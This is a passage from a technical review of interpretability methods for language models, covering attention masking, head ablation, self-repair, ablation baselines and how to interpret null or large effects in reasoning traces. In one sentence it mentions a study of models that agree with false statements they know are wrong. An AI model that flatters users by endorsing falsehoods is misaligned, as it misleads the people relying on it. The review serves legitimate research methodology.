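Masking removed most of the effect of the names and left ordinary accuracy almost unchanged. It took removing 80 of the model's 448 heads to reduce the effect nearly as much, and by then the model got most ordinary questions wrong. Many heads apparently attend to the names, and those heads are also used for other tasks. A researcher who had removed only the top 20 heads might have concluded that the names had little effect.

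The same study tested attention as a proxy. Across 13 groups of layers, the attention that markers gave to the names had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the effect of masking those links. Across the 448 heads, its correlation with the effect of removing a head was 0.01. Khan and colleagues conclude that attention is a fair guide for layers but a poor one for heads. However, the two tests used different interventions. Removing a head removes the information it takes from all tokens, so its attention to one set of tokens need not predict the result. Masking only the markers' attention to the names within each head would be a fairer test.

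### Where to put the zero

Head zeroing is also easy to get wrong in code. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited an existing program for zeroing heads in GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters and 144 heads in 12 layers. The program used a hook, code that changes an intermediate result while the model runs, to zero a head-sized slice of the attention block's output.

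After the output projection, a slice of the attention block's output no longer corresponds to one head. The block concatenates its heads' outputs and multiplies them by the projection, which mixes them. Suppose two heads output 3 and 5, and the projection returns their sum and difference, 8 and −2. Zeroing the first head before the projection gives 5 and −5. Zeroing the first number after the projection gives 0 and −2, which removes part of the second head's contribution and leaves part of the first's.

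Huang compared the two placements on a copying task. The prompt contained four random words, a full stop and the first three words again, and the model had to produce the fourth. The correlation between the two sets of head effects was only 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap, so the old program's ranking was close to useless. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model from the same family, the correlation was 0.001, and the top five again did not overlap.

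The researcher can catch this mistake by running the model once with the hook before collecting results and confirming that exactly one head's slice of the projection's input is zero and the rest is unchanged. Huang includes such a test with the code. For masking, the equivalent check is that the masked weights are exactly zero and each row still sums to 1.

### Full and pattern-preserving ablation

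Removing a head changes the input to all later layers, so later heads may attend to different tokens. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, distinguish two ways to handle this. In a full ablation, the researcher sets the head's output to zero and lets all later computation change. A pattern-preserving ablation takes two runs:

1. Run the model normally and save the attention weights of every head.
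2. Run it again with the chosen head's output set to zero, but make every head use its saved weights.

In the second run, later heads attend to the same positions as before, though the information at those positions may differ. The result therefore does not include any effect the removed head has on where later heads attend.

A pattern-preserving ablation can hide an important head. Induction heads, for example, continue repeated sequences. If A was followed by B earlier and A appears again, they raise the probability of B. To find that B, they depend on a head in an earlier layer that marks each token with the identity of the token before it. Fully ablating the earlier head breaks this search. In a pattern-preserving ablation, the induction head keeps its saved attention weights, so it still attends to B and can copy it, and the earlier head would seem unimportant.

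Olsson and colleagues used pattern-preserving ablation for their main results. In a model made only of attention layers, this ablation subtracts from the final scores exactly the terms that pass through the head, apart from a rescaling. This is no longer true in ordinary language models, because their feed-forward blocks are nonlinear.

The choice between the two methods may not always matter. In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) removed heads one at a time and measured how well the model's word probabilities still matched human reading times. Both methods gave similar results. This may not hold for long reasoning, because their largest model had 410 million parameters and predicting reading times is very different from solving a problem in thousands of tokens.

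Saving the weights is also impractical for long traces. With 1,920 heads and 10,000 tokens, there are about 96 billion weights on or below the diagonal, and they take up 192 gigabytes at two bytes each. Running the normal and altered models side by side, one layer at a time, avoids storing all the weights. The method also needs the same text in both runs. If the altered model writes its own continuation, the normal model has to process each new token as well to supply the weights.

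A researcher can freeze the attention weights in a masking experiment too. If masking s3 in layer 10 makes later layers attend more to s4, freezing the attention weights in those later layers separates the effect of losing s3's content from the effect of the shift in attention.

### Which tokens lose access

A mask must specify which tokens can no longer attend to the chosen step. If only the answer tokens are blocked from attending to s3 in the pens trace, information from s3 can still reach the answer through s4. The test then measures whether the answer uses s3 directly, so it suits answer attention. Forward attention includes attention from tokens throughout the rest of the trace, so its matching test blocks all later tokens. Activation change isn't defined by which tokens attend to the step, so neither test fits it closely.

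It's easy to mask attention one token too late. If the answer is just "8" and the researcher masks attention to s3 only from the "8" itself, the probability of the "8" can't change, because the model has already computed it at the previous token. The mask has to include attention from that previous token. Geva and colleagues avoided the problem by masking attention from the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the completion.

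The tokens within the step should still be able to attend to one another. Otherwise the mask also changes how the model processes the step, and the result no longer isolates the step's link to later text.

### One layer, several layers or all of them

When attention to some tokens is masked in a single layer, the model can often still get information from them in another layer. Geva and colleagues therefore masked windows of consecutive layers, nine at a time in the 48-layer GPT-2 and five at a time in the 28-layer GPT-J. Moving the window through the model showed two stages. Blocking the words outside the subject, which state the relation, lowered the probability of the completion most in earlier layers, by 35 to 45 percent. Blocking the subject lowered it most in the middle and upper layers.

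They repeated this with windows of 1, 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21 layers. The two stages appeared at almost every width, and wider windows had larger effects. The exception was GPT-2 with a one-layer window, where blocking the relation words made no significant difference, so testing only single layers would have missed a link that appeared with wider windows. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning* (2024) likewise blocks the last two layers of a small model together, to stop information from leaking through one of them.

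The location of the window matters as much as its width. Khan and colleagues predicted that Laya would read the option names in the first third of its 28 layers. These are the results for several windows on the questions they had set aside for testing:

| Layers in which markers can't read the names | Followed the moved name |
|---|---|
| None | 75.0% |
| 12 to 15 | 65.0% |
| 14 to 17 | 19.4% |
| 16 to 19 | 18.8% |
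| 18 to 21 | 57.5% |
| All 28 | 1.9% |

Moving the window from layers 12–15 to layers 14–17 turned a modest effect into a very large one. In tests on all the questions, masking layer 16 alone lowered the rate by 41 points, compared with 51 points for layers 14–17 together.

Removing all the heads of one layer lowered the rate by at least five points for layers 0, 2, 10, 11, 12 and 15. Masking the link in one layer did so for layers 13, 16, 17 and 20 instead, so a researcher can't use whole-layer ablation to choose the layers for a masking test. Heads in the earlier layers may process the names before the markers attend to them.

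Searching over windows is practical on a fixed trace because it requires no new text. A 48-layer model has 23 windows of four layers if each starts two layers after the last, so testing all of them for 144 sentences takes 3,312 passes. As with heads, the researcher should choose the window on some problems and report its effect on others. If the question is only whether later text depends on reading a step, the researcher can mask every layer instead of choosing a window.

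### Attention masking in *Thought Anchors*

Bogdan and colleagues masked every layer and every head. For each sentence in their 20 traces, they blocked attention from all later tokens, left the text unchanged, and compared the model's next-token probabilities with those from a normal run. The effect of sentence $s$ on a later sentence $t$ is

$$M(s,t)=\frac{1}{|t|}\sum_{i\in t}\ln D_i(s)$$

where $D_i(s)$ is the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities for token $i$. A trace of 144 sentences needs 144 altered passes and one normal pass, and each altered pass gives the effect of one sentence on all later ones.

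Taking logarithms before averaging stops one token from dominating the score. If three tokens have divergences of 0.001, 0.001 and 1, the ordinary average is 0.334, while the average of the logarithms corresponds to a divergence of 0.01. This makes the measure steadier, but it gives a lower score to a sentence whose whole effect falls on one token, such as the number at the end of a calculation.

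The researchers state that they assume token probabilities accurately capture what a sentence means. Masking might only make the choice between "so" and "therefore" less certain, and this would still appear in the divergence as an effect. They also assume that blocking attention doesn't push the model into abnormal behaviour that distorts the results. Training never includes such gaps in attention, which the researchers list as a limitation of the method.

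To check the method, they compared its results with their resampling measure of how much each sentence affects each later one. The two measures were positively correlated in 19 of the 20 traces, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.20 (95 percent confidence interval 0.12 to 0.27). For sentences fewer than five places apart, the average was 0.34 (0.27 to 0.40).

Bogdan and colleagues consider these correlations substantial, given that resampling is noisy and also includes indirect effects. They suggest that the two measures agree better on nearby sentences because more of the influence between those sentences is direct. Distance may also explain some of the agreement. If both measures tend to be highest for neighbouring sentences, they will correlate even if neither detects a logical connection. Comparing only pairs the same distance apart would test this. Either way, a correlation of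 0.34 is too low for one measure to replace the other on a particular pair of sentences.

The researchers also used masking to map links between sentences in the base-16 trace, where the model first gets 20 bits and later 19. Blocking sentence 12, where the model decides to recheck the 20, strongly affected sentence 43, which deals with the conflict between the two results, and sentence 66, which explains it. Blocking sentence 32, which gives the decimal value, affected the later decision to verify that value and the sentence that confirms it. The links they list don't include sentence 13, which mattered most under resampling. This fits the idea that its effect is mostly indirect. These links are peaks picked from one trace, so they illustrate the method more than they test it.

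### Fixed trace or free continuation

On a fixed trace, the researcher can compare the same tokens with and without the intervention, so even small effects are visible. But the model can't respond to the intervention by writing something else. With free continuation, the intervention stays in place while the model writes, and the researcher usually measures accuracy over many attempts. The model may then work out the missing content again, or it may go wrong in a way that a fixed trace wouldn't show.

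Small disturbances also add up over a long continuation. If an intervention caused a fatal error at one token in 10,000, it would ruin about 34 percent of traces with 4,200 tokens. On a fixed trace, the same disturbance might be too small to detect.

Bogdan and colleagues used free continuation to test receiver heads. They chose 32 MATH problems that the model solved between 10 and 90 percent of the time, removed up to 512 heads, and had the model answer each problem 16 times. They counted a response as wrong if it reached 16,384 tokens without an answer. This rule could have confused bad reasoning with a failure to stop, so they repeated the main comparison without the unfinished responses. The difference between receiver heads and other heads remained.

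### Accuracy or log-probability

Accuracy can stay the same even when masking has an effect. Suppose masking s3 lowers the probability of the answer 8 from 0.99 to 0.60. If the model always gives its most likely answer, its accuracy doesn't change, although the natural logarithm of the probability falls by 0.50. Sampling many answers would reveal the change, but it takes more compute than reading the probability directly.

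Huang measured both accuracy and the average log-probability of the right word on GPT-2 small. On the copying task, accuracy was 99.5 percent and the average log-probability was −0.83, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.44. The right word was nearly always the most likely one, but its probability could fall a lot before another word overtook it. On sums of two numbers from 1 to 20, accuracy was 0.0 percent, so no ablation could lower it, but the average log-probability was −7.44 and could still fall.

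The same issue affects tests on reasoning models when the problems are too easy or too hard. Researchers can exclude such problems, as Bogdan and colleagues did, or measure the log-probability of the answer. This measure is also more specific than a KL divergence over all tokens, which rises with any change in wording. But it does not detect steps that influence the reasoning without changing the answer on a fixed trace.

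### Matched controls

Removing any part of a model is likely to do some damage, so the effect has to be compared with a control. For heads, the usual control is to remove the same number of other heads from the same layers. Bogdan and colleagues did this because receiver heads are more common in late layers, so random heads from the whole model would also have differed in depth. When they removed 512 heads, more than half of the heads in some late layers counted as receiver heads, which left too few others to use as controls. In those layers, they used the heads with the lowest kurtosis, so some heads were in both groups. The overlap makes the two conditions more alike, so the measured difference is probably too small.

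A good control for blocking a link is to block other links in the same layers. When Khan and colleagues stopped the markers from reading the question, the text or the other options, the share of choices that followed the moved name changed by at most 5.9 percentage points in any window. Blocking the descriptions raised that share from 75.0 to 90.6 percent. General damage to the model is unlikely to explain why two masks in the same layers had opposite effects.

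For reasoning steps, the control should be a step of similar length and position. It should also account for how much attention the step receives. In the masking formula, the factor $a/(1-a)$ is 0.43 for a step with a weight of 0.3 and 0.01 for a step with a weight of 0.01, so masking high-attention steps will tend to change the model's activations more, even if attention is unrelated to importance. One remedy is to mask enough tokens from other steps to remove the same total attention.

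Huang gives a worked example of matched controls for heads. Huang split the 200 copying examples in half, choosing heads on one half and testing them on the other. The five heads with the largest effects were three in layer 0, one in layer 1 and one in layer 11. On the test half, removing one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which multiplies its probability by about 0.66. The ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same in both halves, with a correlation of 0.974.

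The comparison used 1,000 random sets of five heads and another 1,000 sets with the same number of heads from each layer as the chosen five. The average effects were 0.029 for the random sets and 0.051 for the layer-matched ones. No set of either kind reached the chosen heads' average effect, so both comparisons give a p-value of 1/1001, or about 0.001. The comparison needed no extra runs because Huang had already measured each head separately and only had to average the results. For the same reason, it doesn't show what happens when five heads are missing at once.

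The chosen heads clearly mattered for copying, but they might have mattered for any task, so Huang subtracted the effect of removing them on sums from the effect on copying. The difference was 0.139, which means that removing them also lowered the log-probability of the correct sums by about 0.27. Random sets had an average difference of 0.011, but they varied so much that the result wasn't significant (p = 0.078). In a preplanned repeat with 500 examples per task, the difference was only 0.056 (p = 0.274). The chosen heads still had a larger effect than matched heads, but the evidence that they were specific to copying was weaker. In DistilGPT2, the difference between tasks was 0.492, which was significant (p = 0.001).

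The study covers two small, related models, one way of splitting the data and one comparison task. It doesn't cover replacing the heads' output with an average instead of zero. Its figures are weak evidence about reasoning models, but its specificity test is easy to adapt. In the pens trace, a researcher could mask s2 and measure how much the probability of the 4 in s3 drops, since the 4 may come from s2. They could then compare that with the drop for the words "So the cost is", which don't depend on the result of the division.

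## When zeroing attention has no effect

Suppose a researcher stops the answer from attending to s3 in layers 20 to 24 of a 48-layer model, and the model still answers 8. Step s3 may still be important, because the mask blocked one route from s3 to the answer, and information from s3 may have reached the answer by another.

### Other routes from a step to the answer

The answer can still attend to s3 in the 43 layers outside the mask. Xu and colleagues found that dependence on earlier reasoning weakens in deep layers even in traces that end in a correct answer, so masking only the last layers may remove little that the model was using.

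Masking attention to a step can also have no effect because an earlier layer has already copied the step's result. If a head in layer 12 copies the 8 from s3 to the token where the model predicts its answer, the residual stream carries the 8 to later layers. Layers 20 to 24 then don't need to attend to s3, because the vector they receive already contains the 8.

Other tokens may also hold the content. While the model processes s4, a head may copy the 8 from s3 into the hidden state of a word such as "Check", where answer tokens can read it. *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B in which many later tokens attend strongly to the word "round" once it has appeared in a logic problem. If the researcher masks only the answer tokens' attention to s3, those tokens can still read such copies, even when the mask covers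 every layer. *CASE* (2026) similarly proves that an answer can depend on an instruction in the prompt through the hidden states of the reasoning in between, even when answer tokens can't attend to the instruction in any layer or head.

Wei and colleagues describe an approximate form of masking that leaves this route open by design. It removes a unit from each head's weighted sum and rescales the other weights, but leaves the keys and values of later units unchanged. Fully removing the unit would change those too, but the researchers neglect this as a second-order effect. It could be the main effect for a step whose result many later tokens have copied.

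Finally, later text may repeat the content. Blocking every later token from attending to s3, in every layer, prevents hidden copies of s3, but the fixed text of s4 still includes "8 dollars". *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) describes an extreme case in models that reason in a series of vectors instead of words. The model needs each vector to build the next, but the last one contains everything the answer requires, so corrupting the earlier ones after the last is built doesn't change the answer.

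### When either of two layers is enough

Single-layer tests can miss a lot. Suppose the pens trace ends with s3, so no later step repeats the 8, and attention from the answer to s3 can carry the 8 in either layer 10 or layer 20.

| Layers where the answer can't attend to s3 | Log-probability of 8 | Probability of 8 | Loss in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.10 | 0.90 | |
| 10 | −0.12 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
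| 20 | −0.15 | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| 10 and 20 | −2.50 | 0.08 | 2.40 |

If only layer 10 is masked, layer 20 still reads the 8, and if only layer 20 is masked, the residual stream still carries what layer 10 read. The losses from masking each layer alone sum to 0.07, which is 3 percent of the loss from masking both together. A researcher who tested one layer at a time would conclude that the answer hardly depends on s3.

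Testing pairs of layers only partly solves the problem. A 48-layer model has 1,128 pairs, and if three layers can each supply the 8, masking any two of them still has little effect. It's more efficient to mask all the layers and then reopen one at a time, with the rest still masked. This takes 49 runs and finds every layer that can supply the 8 on its own.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that activation patching has the same problem. The measured effect of patching one component includes its interactions with other components, so it depends on their state. They show this in GPT-2 on indirect object identification (IOI), where the model must complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. Patching either missed components whose importance depended on others or overstated their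 importance.

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, found strong redundancy among the positions a small model attends to when it answers. The model has three layers with two heads each. It solves short chains of arithmetic by producing six vectors, called latent thoughts, between an opening and a closing marker, and then answers. On problems the model had solved, they masked the answer's attention to all eight of these positions, in every layer and head, and then reopened one position at a time.

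| Only position left open | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 3.8% |
| Opening marker | 4.9% |
| Thought 1 | 87% |
| Thought 2 | 97% |
| Thought 3 | 94% |
| Thought 4 | 80% |
| Thought 5 | 47% |
| Thought 6 | 28% |
| Closing marker | 4% |

Any one of the first four thoughts is enough for at least 80 percent of the answers, so blocking only one would probably have changed little. The fifth thought supports a right answer 47 percent of the time when all the other positions are blocked, though it looks irrelevant in a different test. When Liang and Pan replaced its hidden state with one from a problem with a different intermediate result, the model switched to that problem's answer in only 0.5 percent of cases.

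Redundancy also occurs in larger models. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested Qwen3-235B on four-digit multiplication with filler tokens, which have no useful content but still raise accuracy. The benefit remained when the researchers blocked the last stretch of filler from attending to the worked examples in the prompt, and even when they blocked it from attending to everything before it. From this and other tests, they conclude that the benefit is spread over the sequence and has no single dominant attention pathway. The masks also left the answer tokens able to attend directly to the question.

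### Self-repair

In the two-layer case, both layers do the same thing whether or not the researcher intervenes. But later parts of a model can also compensate for an ablation by changing their output, which researchers call self-repair.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model as it completed factual statements. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed directly to the score of the model's original top token. In one example, ablating the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute more. They called this the Hydra effect. Late feed-forward blocks, which often push the top token's score down, also pushed it down less.

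When middle layers were ablated, the two changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost score. A layer that contributes 2.0 to the score would then appear to contribute only 0.6. McGrath and colleagues warn against treating a weak ablation effect as a sign that a component is unimportant.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found that models from several families self-repair on ordinary text when a single attention head is removed. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

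One cause is rescaling. Before computing the final scores, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves the remaining contributions larger than before. Suppose a head contributes 0.30 to a token with a score of 15, and its removal scales up the rest by 2 percent. The new score is 14.7 × 1.02 = 14.994, a drop of only 0.006. The token's lead over a rival with a score of 12 falls from 3 to about 2.75, so measuring the lead captures much more of the loss. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30 percent of a head's direct contribution.

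Zeroing a head is especially likely to shrink the residual stream. For one head in a small Pythia model, zeroing shrank the stream on all the tokens where the head contributed most, compared with 91 percent when the researchers substituted the head's output on other text. For another head, zeroing could raise the correct token's score even where the head had been supporting that token. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero-ablation or holding the LayerNorm divisor fixed. Masking a step should disturb the stream less than zeroing a head, because the head still writes an average of the values it can read.

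More recent work suggests that some of the compensation is already active before the ablation. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) had four models judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict. Other components, which the researchers call counterweights, opposed the verdict in the intact model and opposed it less as the researchers weakened the main neurons' signal. Of the 81 components they tested downstream of those neurons, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the signal, 52 as counterweights and 16 by reinforcing it. On this account, no component switches on in response to an ablation. The study covers one task and one answer token, and rescaling explained at most 4.5 percent of the response there.

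A small loss can mean different things depending on whether the model has backups or counterweights. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, one component adds an amount to the right token's score, and a later component that responds to it subtracts 70 percent of that amount. Removing the first component then lowers the score by only the remaining 30 percent, which is that component's true net effect. If a backup had compensated for the removal instead, the first component would have been supplying the full amount in the intact model, and the small loss would show only that the model had a replacement.

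*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a more widespread kind of opposition. On nearly all tokens of ordinary text, layers in five of seven model families partly reverse what the previous layer wrote. The cosine similarity between the outputs of neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, and a layer reversed more when the previous one had written more. So if a mask makes one layer write less, the next layer probably removes less, which shrinks the mask's final effect. The reversals were most frequent at tokens such as numbers, punctuation and line breaks, which are common in mathematical traces.

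*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses compensation to find components that ordinary ablation misses. The method removes the main heads for a task, then ranks the remaining heads by how much the effect of ablating each one grows. On IOI in GPT-2 small, a known backup head ranked above another head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model. A researcher could adapt this to reasoning steps by masking s4 and measuring how much this increases the effect of masking s3.

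Most of this evidence comes from predicting a single token after a short text. It shows that self-repair can hide an effect, but not how much it hides in a reasoning trace of thousands of tokens.

### Changing one step at a time

The text of a trace contains redundancy of its own. Nikankin and colleagues tested for it by changing a single step and leaving the others alone. They did this in four ways:

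- They deleted the step.
- They replaced it with repetitions of "Let me think...", padded to the same number of tokens.
- They replaced it with a paraphrase written by Gemini 2.5 Flash.
- They replaced its activations with an average, which they computed by inserting the same step into ten randomly chosen traces.

In the vast majority of cases, no intervention meaningfully changed how often the model answered correctly. The researchers attribute this to redundancy, meaning the model can recover the answer from other steps even when the changed step is important.

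The null result for paraphrases is weak evidence about a step's importance, because a model that relies on the step's meaning should give the same answer when only the wording changes. The deletion result is more informative, because the answer usually stayed the same even though deletion removes a step from every layer at once, not just the selected layers that a mask covers. We should therefore expect a null result from a narrower mask, even for an important step.

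The small cores that Nikankin and colleagues found support this reading, because the steps in a core become necessary once their substitutes are removed. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their analyses don't fully handle later sentences with several independent causes, each sufficient on its own.

The single-step changes did affect the model's computation. Nikankin and colleagues measured how far the activations of later steps moved after each change. Deletion and filler generally moved them further than paraphrases and averaged activations did, and steps with a large shift under one intervention tended to have one under the others. These shifts rarely affected the answer, at least by the measure they used.

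### Weak measures and small samples

With five sampled answers, that measure could change only in jumps of 20 percentage points. If deleting a step lowers the chance of a right answer from 0.95 to 0.85, the expected number of right answers falls from 4.75 to 4.25 out of five, which is easy to miss in a single trace. Accuracy can also hide an effect when problems are too easy or too hard.

Small samples make a null result even weaker evidence. If a mask changes the answer in none of 20 traces, the true rate of change could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1 percent takes about 300 traces with no change. Similarly, suppose accuracy is 80 percent without a mask and 78 percent with it, on 100 problems with one attempt each. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent, the 95 percent interval for the change in accuracy runs from a loss of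 13 points to a gain of 9.

*Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) reports intervals for the effects of its ablations. For one attention head, the estimated effect on accuracy was −0.06, with an interval from −0.14 to 0. The paper doesn't count this as an effect, but the interval includes losses of up to 14 percentage points.

The choice of intervention can also produce a null result. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), a study of models that agree with false statements, lists every intervention that had no measurable effect and suggests a reason for each. In one case, the researchers replaced the output of a very small set of attention heads with its average and saw no change. Removing one direction from the same model's activations shifted its behaviour by 10.5 percentage points, so they attribute the null result to the small number of heads they replaced.

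### What a null result supports

A null result at a few layers supports a narrow conclusion, which is that the model didn't need this route, at these layers, to give this output. Wider masks support broader conclusions. In the pens trace, they build up as follows:

| Mask | Conclusion if the probability of 8 stays the same | What could still supply the 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The answer's attention to s3, layers 20 to 24 | The answer doesn't need to read s3 at those layers | Other layers, the residual stream, copies in later tokens, s4 |
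| The answer's attention to s3, all layers | The answer doesn't need to read s3 directly | Copies in later tokens, s4 |
| All later tokens' attention to s3, all layers | The answer doesn't need s3 if the rest of the text stays | s4, or a new calculation from s2 |
| All later tokens' attention to s3 and s4, all layers | The answer doesn't need either written result | A new calculation from s2 or the question |

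Even the widest mask in the table tests only a fixed trace, so it can't show whether s3 mattered by leading the model to write s4.

In a long trace, the researcher has to find the restatements before masking them, for example by searching for later steps that contain the same number or have a similar meaning. The researcher can also widen the mask gradually. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) did this with heads, removing the highest-scoring ones first until none remained. The probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Removing the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers had the same effect only after almost all of the model's heads were gone. The same procedure with steps would show how many a researcher has to mask before the answer changes.

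A wide mask can also miss important effects, because opposing effects can cancel out. If attention to s3 raises the score of 8 by 3 in one layer and lowers it by 3 in another, masking both layers leaves the score unchanged, though masking either one alone would change it. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) therefore counts components as unimportant only if removing any combination of them leaves the output unchanged. There are too many combinations to test them all, so the method samples them at random, and it also removes components partially. For attention masks, a researcher could test random subsets of layers as well as single layers and all layers together.

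A null result also needs a positive control, an intervention that should have an effect if the test works. In the pens trace, blocking the answer from attending to the question and all four steps should make the 8 much less likely. If it doesn't, the code may be faulty, or the measure may not detect a loss. *Gathered, Not Admitted* includes such a check. Some of its ablations had no effect on a control task, but zeroing one feed-forward block lowered accuracy on that task by 22 points, so the test could detect damage there.

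The researcher should also decide in advance how large an effect would matter, and check whether the interval excludes it. Suppose the threshold is a loss of 0.10 in log-probability. An estimated loss of 0.02 with an interval from −0.01 to 0.05 rules out an effect of that size. The same estimate with an interval from −0.30 to 0.34 does not rule it out, and the researcher needs more traces.

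## When zeroing attention has a large effect

Zeroing attention heads removes whatever they contributed, but it also gives later layers inputs that rarely or never occurred in training, because a working head rarely outputs zero. These unfamiliar inputs can cause errors too, so a large drop in accuracy can reflect both the lost information and this more general damage.

### A head's average output and its deviation

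One can split a head's output on a text $x$ into its average over many texts, $\mu$, and its deviation from that average:

$$o(x)=\mu+\delta(x)$$

Only the deviation differs from one problem to the next, so only the deviation can carry information about the pens to later layers. The average acts like a constant input that the later layers adapted to during training. Zeroing removes both parts, while mean ablation replaces the output with $\mu$ and so removes only the deviation.

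Suppose a head's average output across problems has length 10, and its output on a single problem typically differs from that average by a vector of length 2. Zeroing then changes the output by about $\sqrt{100+4}$, or 10.2, while mean ablation changes it by 2. About 96 percent of the squared change from zeroing comes from removing the average, which is the same on every problem. If accuracy falls under zeroing but not under mean ablation, it depends on the head's average output but not on how the output varies between problems.

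Mean ablation has weaknesses too. If a head outputs +10 on half of all texts and −10 on the other half, its average is 0, a value it never produces. An average over similar texts also keeps whatever they have in common, so if every trace in the sample ends in a number, the average may still signal that a number comes next.

### Resampled and optimal ablation

Resampled ablation replaces a head's output with its output on another, randomly chosen text. The head does produce this value on real text, but the value carries information about the wrong problem. If the other trace ends in 15, the model may answer 15, partly because that result was inserted and not just because the 8 was lost. The change is also larger than under mean ablation, at about 2.8 in the example above, because the researcher removes one deviation from the mean and adds another.

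Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), call the loss of information "deletion" and the effect of misleading information "spoofing". To keep spoofing as small as possible, they replace the output with the constant that does the least harm:

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\ \mathbb E_x\big[\mathcal L\big(M(x;a),\,M(x)\big)\big]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction, $M(x;a)$ is its prediction with the head's output fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal L$ measures the difference between them. Fixing the output at a constant removes all its information about the particular text. A random replacement that is independent of the text can't have a lower expected loss than the best constant, because its expected loss is an average of the losses for different constants. If zero, mean or resampled ablation gives a higher loss than the best constant, the excess must therefore come from the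 replacement value.

Li and Janson measured this extra loss for the heads and feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. They also compared each method's ranking of these components with the ranking from matched prompts, where the replacement comes from the same sentence with different names.

| Replacement | Loss under optimal ablation, as a share of the loss with this replacement (median component) | Rank correlation with matched prompts |
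|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resampled | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, about 89 percent of the loss from zeroing came from the zero itself. This result comes from one short task in a small model, and the share may differ for the components that matter most. But the low rank correlation suggests zeroing can also rank components in the wrong order. Matched prompts are hard to use on reasoning traces because two traces rarely line up token for token.

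Zeroing needs no preparation, but for mean ablation the researcher first runs the model once on a sample of traces and keeps a running average for each head. Positions in different traces don't correspond, so the researcher usually averages over all tokens, which mixes numbers, words and line breaks.

Resampled ablation needs an output from a second trace for every token. With 512 heads that each output 128 numbers, the outputs for a 10,000-token trace take up 1.3 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Running the two traces side by side avoids storing these outputs but roughly doubles the compute. The result also depends on which trace supplies the outputs, so the researcher has to repeat the test with several traces.

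Optimal ablation takes the most compute. Li and Janson start from the average and adjust it by gradient descent. If this took 1,000 steps, each on one trace of 4,200 tokens, the model would run forward and backward passes on 4.2 million tokens before the test began. The best constants also depend on which heads are ablated together, so repeating Huang's comparison with 1,000 random sets would take 1,000 fits. A practical compromise is to use mean ablation for the main comparison and its controls, and optimal ablation only for the final set of heads.

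Zeroing can still be useful as a deliberately harsh test of removal, because it leaves nothing of the head's output and its result doesn't depend on a choice of reference texts. If accuracy doesn't fall, that can't be because the replacement preserved part of the head's output. But a fall in accuracy is harder to interpret because zeroing is so harsh.

### From 21 right answers to none

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (Dura, Öztürk and Tekir, 2026) reports one of the largest drops. It tested Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model without special reasoning training, on 32 simple arithmetic word problems. One prompt contained an example with written reasoning, and another contained an example with only the answer.

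They first looked for heads that carry the benefit of the reasoning. They copied each head's output at each token of the reasoning run into the direct-answer run, at the point where the model gives its answer, and measured how much closer this brought the two runs' predictions. They grouped the tokens by part of speech, took the top three heads for each group, and merged the lists, which gave an average of about 12 of the model's 336 heads per problem. Copying all of a problem's chosen heads at once reduced the average divergence between the two runs from 0.39 to 0.24, where the maximum possible is 0.69.

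The researchers then zeroed the chosen heads. The table shows their accuracies, converted to right answers out of 32. "By prediction" means they ranked heads by how similar the whole prediction was to that of the reasoning run, and "by lead" means they used only the right answer's lead over its closest rival.

| Heads set to zero | Bare equation | Direct answer | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
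| None | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Chosen by patching, by prediction | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Chosen by patching, by lead | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Chosen with random activations, by prediction | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Chosen with random activations, by lead | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Random heads | 11 | 5 | 12 |

With written reasoning, zeroing the chosen heads lowered accuracy from 65.63 percent to 0. Zeroing the same number of random heads lowered it to 37.5 percent, so the number of heads removed could account for 9 of the 21 lost answers, regardless of which heads they were. The other 12 are unlikely to be due to chance. On all 12 problems where the two conditions differed, the model was right with the random heads zeroed and wrong with the chosen heads zeroed. If both outcomes were equally likely, such a one-sided result would occur about once in 2,000 tries. But with only 32 problems, the size of the gap is uncertain. The 95 percent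 interval for accuracy with random heads zeroed runs from about 23 to 55 percent.

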